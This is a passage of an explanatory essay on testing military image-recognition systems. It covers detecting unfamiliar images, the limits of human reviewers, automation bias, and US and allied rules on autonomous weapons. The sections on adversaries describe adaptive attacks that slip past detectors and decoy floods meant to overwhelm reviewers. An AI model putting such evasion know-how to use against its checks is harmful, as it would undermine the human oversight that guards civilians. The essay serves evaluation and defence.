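2. Compute the same list for the new picture and measure its distance from the nearest stored lists.
3. Flag the picture if the distance is above a threshold. Developers often set the threshold so that 95% of ordinary pictures pass.

A standard measure of success is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar picture gets a higher strangeness score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing would give 50%. In *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), Zhang, Yang and colleagues compared many methods on networks trained on ImageNet. With a ResNet-50, softmax confidence scored about 85% when the unfamiliar pictures were very different from ImageNet's and about 76% when they were similar. ASH, a more elaborate method, scored about 96% on the very different pictures but only 78% on the similar ones.

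A repainted truck still looks like a truck, so it probably belongs with the similar pictures, where these methods did worst. Newer networks may separate such pictures better, but an evaluator would have to test that on military images. A threshold that passes 95% of ordinary pictures also flags the other 5%, which is 500 false alarms in every 10,000 ordinary pictures.

When a system flags a picture as too strange, or its confidence is too low, it can abstain, giving no label and passing the picture to a person. Suppose a wrong answer costs 20 times as much as a human check. If the system's well-calibrated confidence is *p*, the expected cost of answering is (1 − *p*) × 20, and the cost of abstaining is 1, so the system should abstain whenever *p* is below 95%. This rule depends entirely on calibration. The Air Force's missile program, usually 90% confident, would have abstained, but an equally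 inaccurate program with 97% confidence would have answered every time.

#### How an adversary gets around it

A detector that flags unusual images won't flag a disguise that looks ordinary. A military truck made to look civilian, for example, resembles thousands of training images, all labeled "civilian truck".

An attacker who can compute changes to an image can also design an adaptive attack that keeps the strangeness score low. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) used such attacks to get past ten published methods for detecting attacked images.

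Tramèr later proved that detecting small attacks is nearly as hard as classifying the attacked pictures correctly, if computing time is unlimited. Suppose a system accepts every original picture, and either correctly labels or flags every altered version within a distance of 2*d*. Given a picture altered by at most *d*, a very slow program could search all the pictures within *d* of it until it found one that the system accepts. The search must succeed, because the original is among them. Any picture it finds is within 2*d* of the original, so the system labels it correctly. The detector and the search together form a classifier that resists changes of up to *d*. Robust classifiers are hard to build, so a tester should be suspicious of a detector that seems to catch nearly every attack.

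An adversary may find it easier to cause too many flags than to avoid them. If an army covers sheds, tractors and wrecks with odd patterns, the system abstains on all of them and the reviewers fall behind. The reviewers can then leave pictures unchecked or raise the threshold, which lets more disguised launchers through without a flag.

Abstaining is better at protecting civilians than at countering enemies. A drone that breaks off its attack whenever a vehicle looks strange will spare a strangely painted bus, but it will also spare every military truck with strange paint, which is enough for a crew that only wants to survive.

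### What reviewers see and what they miss

Most armed forces rely on a person to catch the recognizer's mistakes. How much that person can do depends first on how rare the targets are. If 50 of 10,000 vehicles are launchers, a recognizer that finds 90% of the launchers and has a 2% false-alarm rate on the other vehicles will flag 45 launchers and 199 other vehicles. Only 45 of those 244 alerts, or 18%, are right. For half of the alerts to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.45%.

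Suppose a careful reviewer approves 90% of the correct alerts and 10% of the false ones, while a hurried reviewer, who approves nearly everything that looks plausible, approves 95% of the correct alerts and 50% of the false ones.

| | Launchers | Other vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| On the ground | 50 | 9,950 |
| Flagged by the recognizer | 45 | 199 |
| Approved by the careful reviewer | 41 | 20 |
| Approved by the hurried reviewer | 43 | 100 |

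The careful reviewer removes most of the false alarms, but a third of the approved targets are still wrong. With the hurried reviewer, 70% are wrong.

Decoys add to the reviewer's work. If the recognizer also flags 180 of 200 dummy launchers, the reviewer has 424 alerts to check instead of 244. At two minutes each, that takes about 14 hours instead of 8. The dummies are also harder to reject than ordinary false alarms because they are built to look like real launchers.

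#### Missed launchers produce no alerts

The five launchers that the recognizer missed never reach either reviewer, so reviewing alerts can only lower the share of launchers found. Suppose a new disguise cuts the recognizer's recall from 90% to 10%. A reviewer now gets 204 alerts instead of 244, and may conclude that the enemy has moved its launchers elsewhere.

To notice the disguise, somebody has to look at vehicles the system did not flag. If an analyst checks 500 of them at random, the chance of finding at least one missed launcher is about 23% before the disguise and 91% after it. A single find proves little, but regular checks would soon show the difference if the analyst can recognize a disguised launcher. Comparing the alerts with another sensor or reports from the ground would help when the disguise fools people too.

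People often miss rare objects in this kind of search. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers look for tools in pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when one picture in 100 did. Launchers are far rarer than that among the unflagged vehicles. Testers can measure an analyst's miss rate by secretly adding pictures of known launchers and counting how many the analyst finds.

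The same result supports using a recognizer, because the recognizer raises the share of launchers in what the analyst looks at from 0.5% to 18%. That should make each launcher easier to spot.

#### Automation bias

People also tend to accept a computer's suggestion even when they have evidence against it, and to stop looking for problems when it raises no alarm. Psychologists call this automation bias. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested it with students who watched gauges in a simulated flight. Some had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, those students noticed it 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had no aid. Students with the aid also often followed its wrong advice when the gauges contradicted it.

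Experience reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. These were professionals doing their usual task on still pictures, so the result is better evidence about image analysts than the flight simulation is, though the radiologists were not under fire or time pressure.

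Knowing a little about AI may make people more likely to rely on it too much. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft with advice from a person or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew somewhat more relied on it too much, and the effect leveled off among the most knowledgeable. A short introductory course for analysts could therefore do harm if it teaches mainly what the software can do.

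An evaluator can reduce reviewers' bias toward the software's label by having them write down what they see before the label appears, at least for a random sample of alerts. Comparing their answers with and without the label shows how much they rely on it.

Reviewers also need information that the system doesn't have. Air Force Times, citing CNN's sources, reported that the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, used coordinates from outdated intelligence. A reviewer who checks a target against the same outdated intelligence won't catch the mistake.

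*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander in the Middle East, as promising that people "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". It also reports that 20 people using Maven Smart System did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. That comparison covers staffing but not errors. If each of the 20 now approves far more targets than before, people still make the final decisions, but their approval is a weaker check on errors.

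### What the official rules require

The main US rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems. The Congressional Research Service (2026) dates its latest update to January 2023. On June 5, 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered a new version within 90 days, by September 3, and yearly reviews after that. As of late September the government had published nothing, according to a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua by 谭 (2026), *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*. No new version appears to have come out by early December, so the 2023 text is still the latest public version.

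That text addresses deception directly by requiring that testing before fielding give enough confidence that a weapon will work as expected against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The Federation of American Scientists noted at the time that the 2012 version already listed decoys among the possible causes of failure. According to Army Recognition, senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before development and again before deployment unless it is exempt. People must also be able to step in if the weapon starts to behave in unintended ways, according to the summary in AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*.

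The directive requires developers who change the software after fielding to test it again to make sure the change hasn't damaged its safety features. This testing is part of *R*. A unit that retrains a weapon's recognizer overnight can meet the requirement only if it has an automatic test ready.

The directive sets no minimum recall or maximum false-alarm rate. It also doesn't ban any particular weapon, Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official who later coauthored the aircraft experiment, told Breaking Defense (2023). Outsiders can't see how strictly the department applies the directive. Officials repeatedly declined to tell DefenseScoop (2023) which weapons had gone through the review.

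The directive requires appropriate human judgment over the use of force, and it covers weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves once someone has switched them on. A defense official described it more strictly in June 2026, telling reporters for NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that a human operator "has always been in the loop".

A recognizer that only draws boxes for an analyst isn't a weapon in this sense, so the weapon review may never cover it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition should include software that selects targets and directs the weapons. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) also calls for the update to tighten the definitions. Even the CSIS wording depends on whether an operator still has to intervene, so it might not cover a system whose alerts a hurried analyst approves one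 after another.

The June memorandum sets a stricter standard in one respect. It defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions", which an ordinary test score doesn't measure. It requires the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to submit standard testing methods within 120 days, but allows them to keep the methods secret. It also orders faster adoption of commercial AI. Senator Ruben Gallego objected to that combination in a letter the same month, warning that an adversary could manipulate a hastily fielded system into causing an incident, which might lead the country where it happened to restrict American use of its bases or airspace (Gallego, 2026). An adversary with that goal would try to cause a false alarm in a particular place, so a threat model that covers only hidden launchers would miss this kind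 of attack.

Allied rules are mostly general principles. The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares several of them. Britain requires "appropriate human oversight", and NATO asks for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" along with clear human responsibility. In September 2025, 42 states called for "meaningful human control". These phrases don't give testers a limit on how many launchers a system may miss.

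A treaty on autonomous weapons is not close. According to 谭's report, which relays the Washington Post, American and Russian diplomats cut several requirements from a UN draft in September 2026, including that weapons behave predictably and reliably and that a person review targets identified by AI before an attack. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that in November the 128 states in the UN's conventional weapons convention failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate binding rules. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to opposition from the United States and Russia.

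### Deciding by use

How far it is reasonable to rely on a recognizer depends on what happens after a mistake and whether anyone can still correct it. So the same recognizer may be good enough for one use and far too unreliable for another.

- Sorting images. The software decides which footage analysts watch first. A low score is acceptable here if analysts find more this way than they would by choosing footage at random, because a missed launcher stays in the archive. The unit should still have people watch a random share of the low-ranked footage, and rerun the archive after every retraining. Nobody should report an area as empty because the software found nothing there.

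- Cueing an analyst. The software draws the boxes, and a person decides what they show. The unit needs recent precision and recall figures for the current place and season, enough staff to check every alert, and information from outside the system. Once somebody confirms a new disguise, the unit should treat areas cleared by the software as unsearched until the retrained version has passed its tests. If the alerts outnumber what the staff can check, the unit should search a smaller area, since raising the threshold would hide the problem.

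- Guiding a weapon. A false alarm can kill people within seconds. With the false-alarm rate from the example, a weapon that acted alone on every alert would attack 199 wrong vehicles for every 45 launchers. To keep the expected number of wrong attacks to one in 10,000 vehicles, the rate would have to be 0.01%, and showing that with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 independent vehicles without a single false alarm. A new disguise or a new kind of civilian vehicle could make even that result out of date. A person who can see the target clearly should therefore confirm each attack. Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times leaves the final decision to an operator, according to the article that Air Force Times carried. Jamming can cut the link to that person, which gives armies a strong reason to let the drone continue alone. Unless the weapon has passed adversarial tests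 for that area and period, and civilians are known to be absent, it should break off the attack when the link fails. Any approval to continue should expire on a fixed date, and sooner if the enemy changes its disguises.
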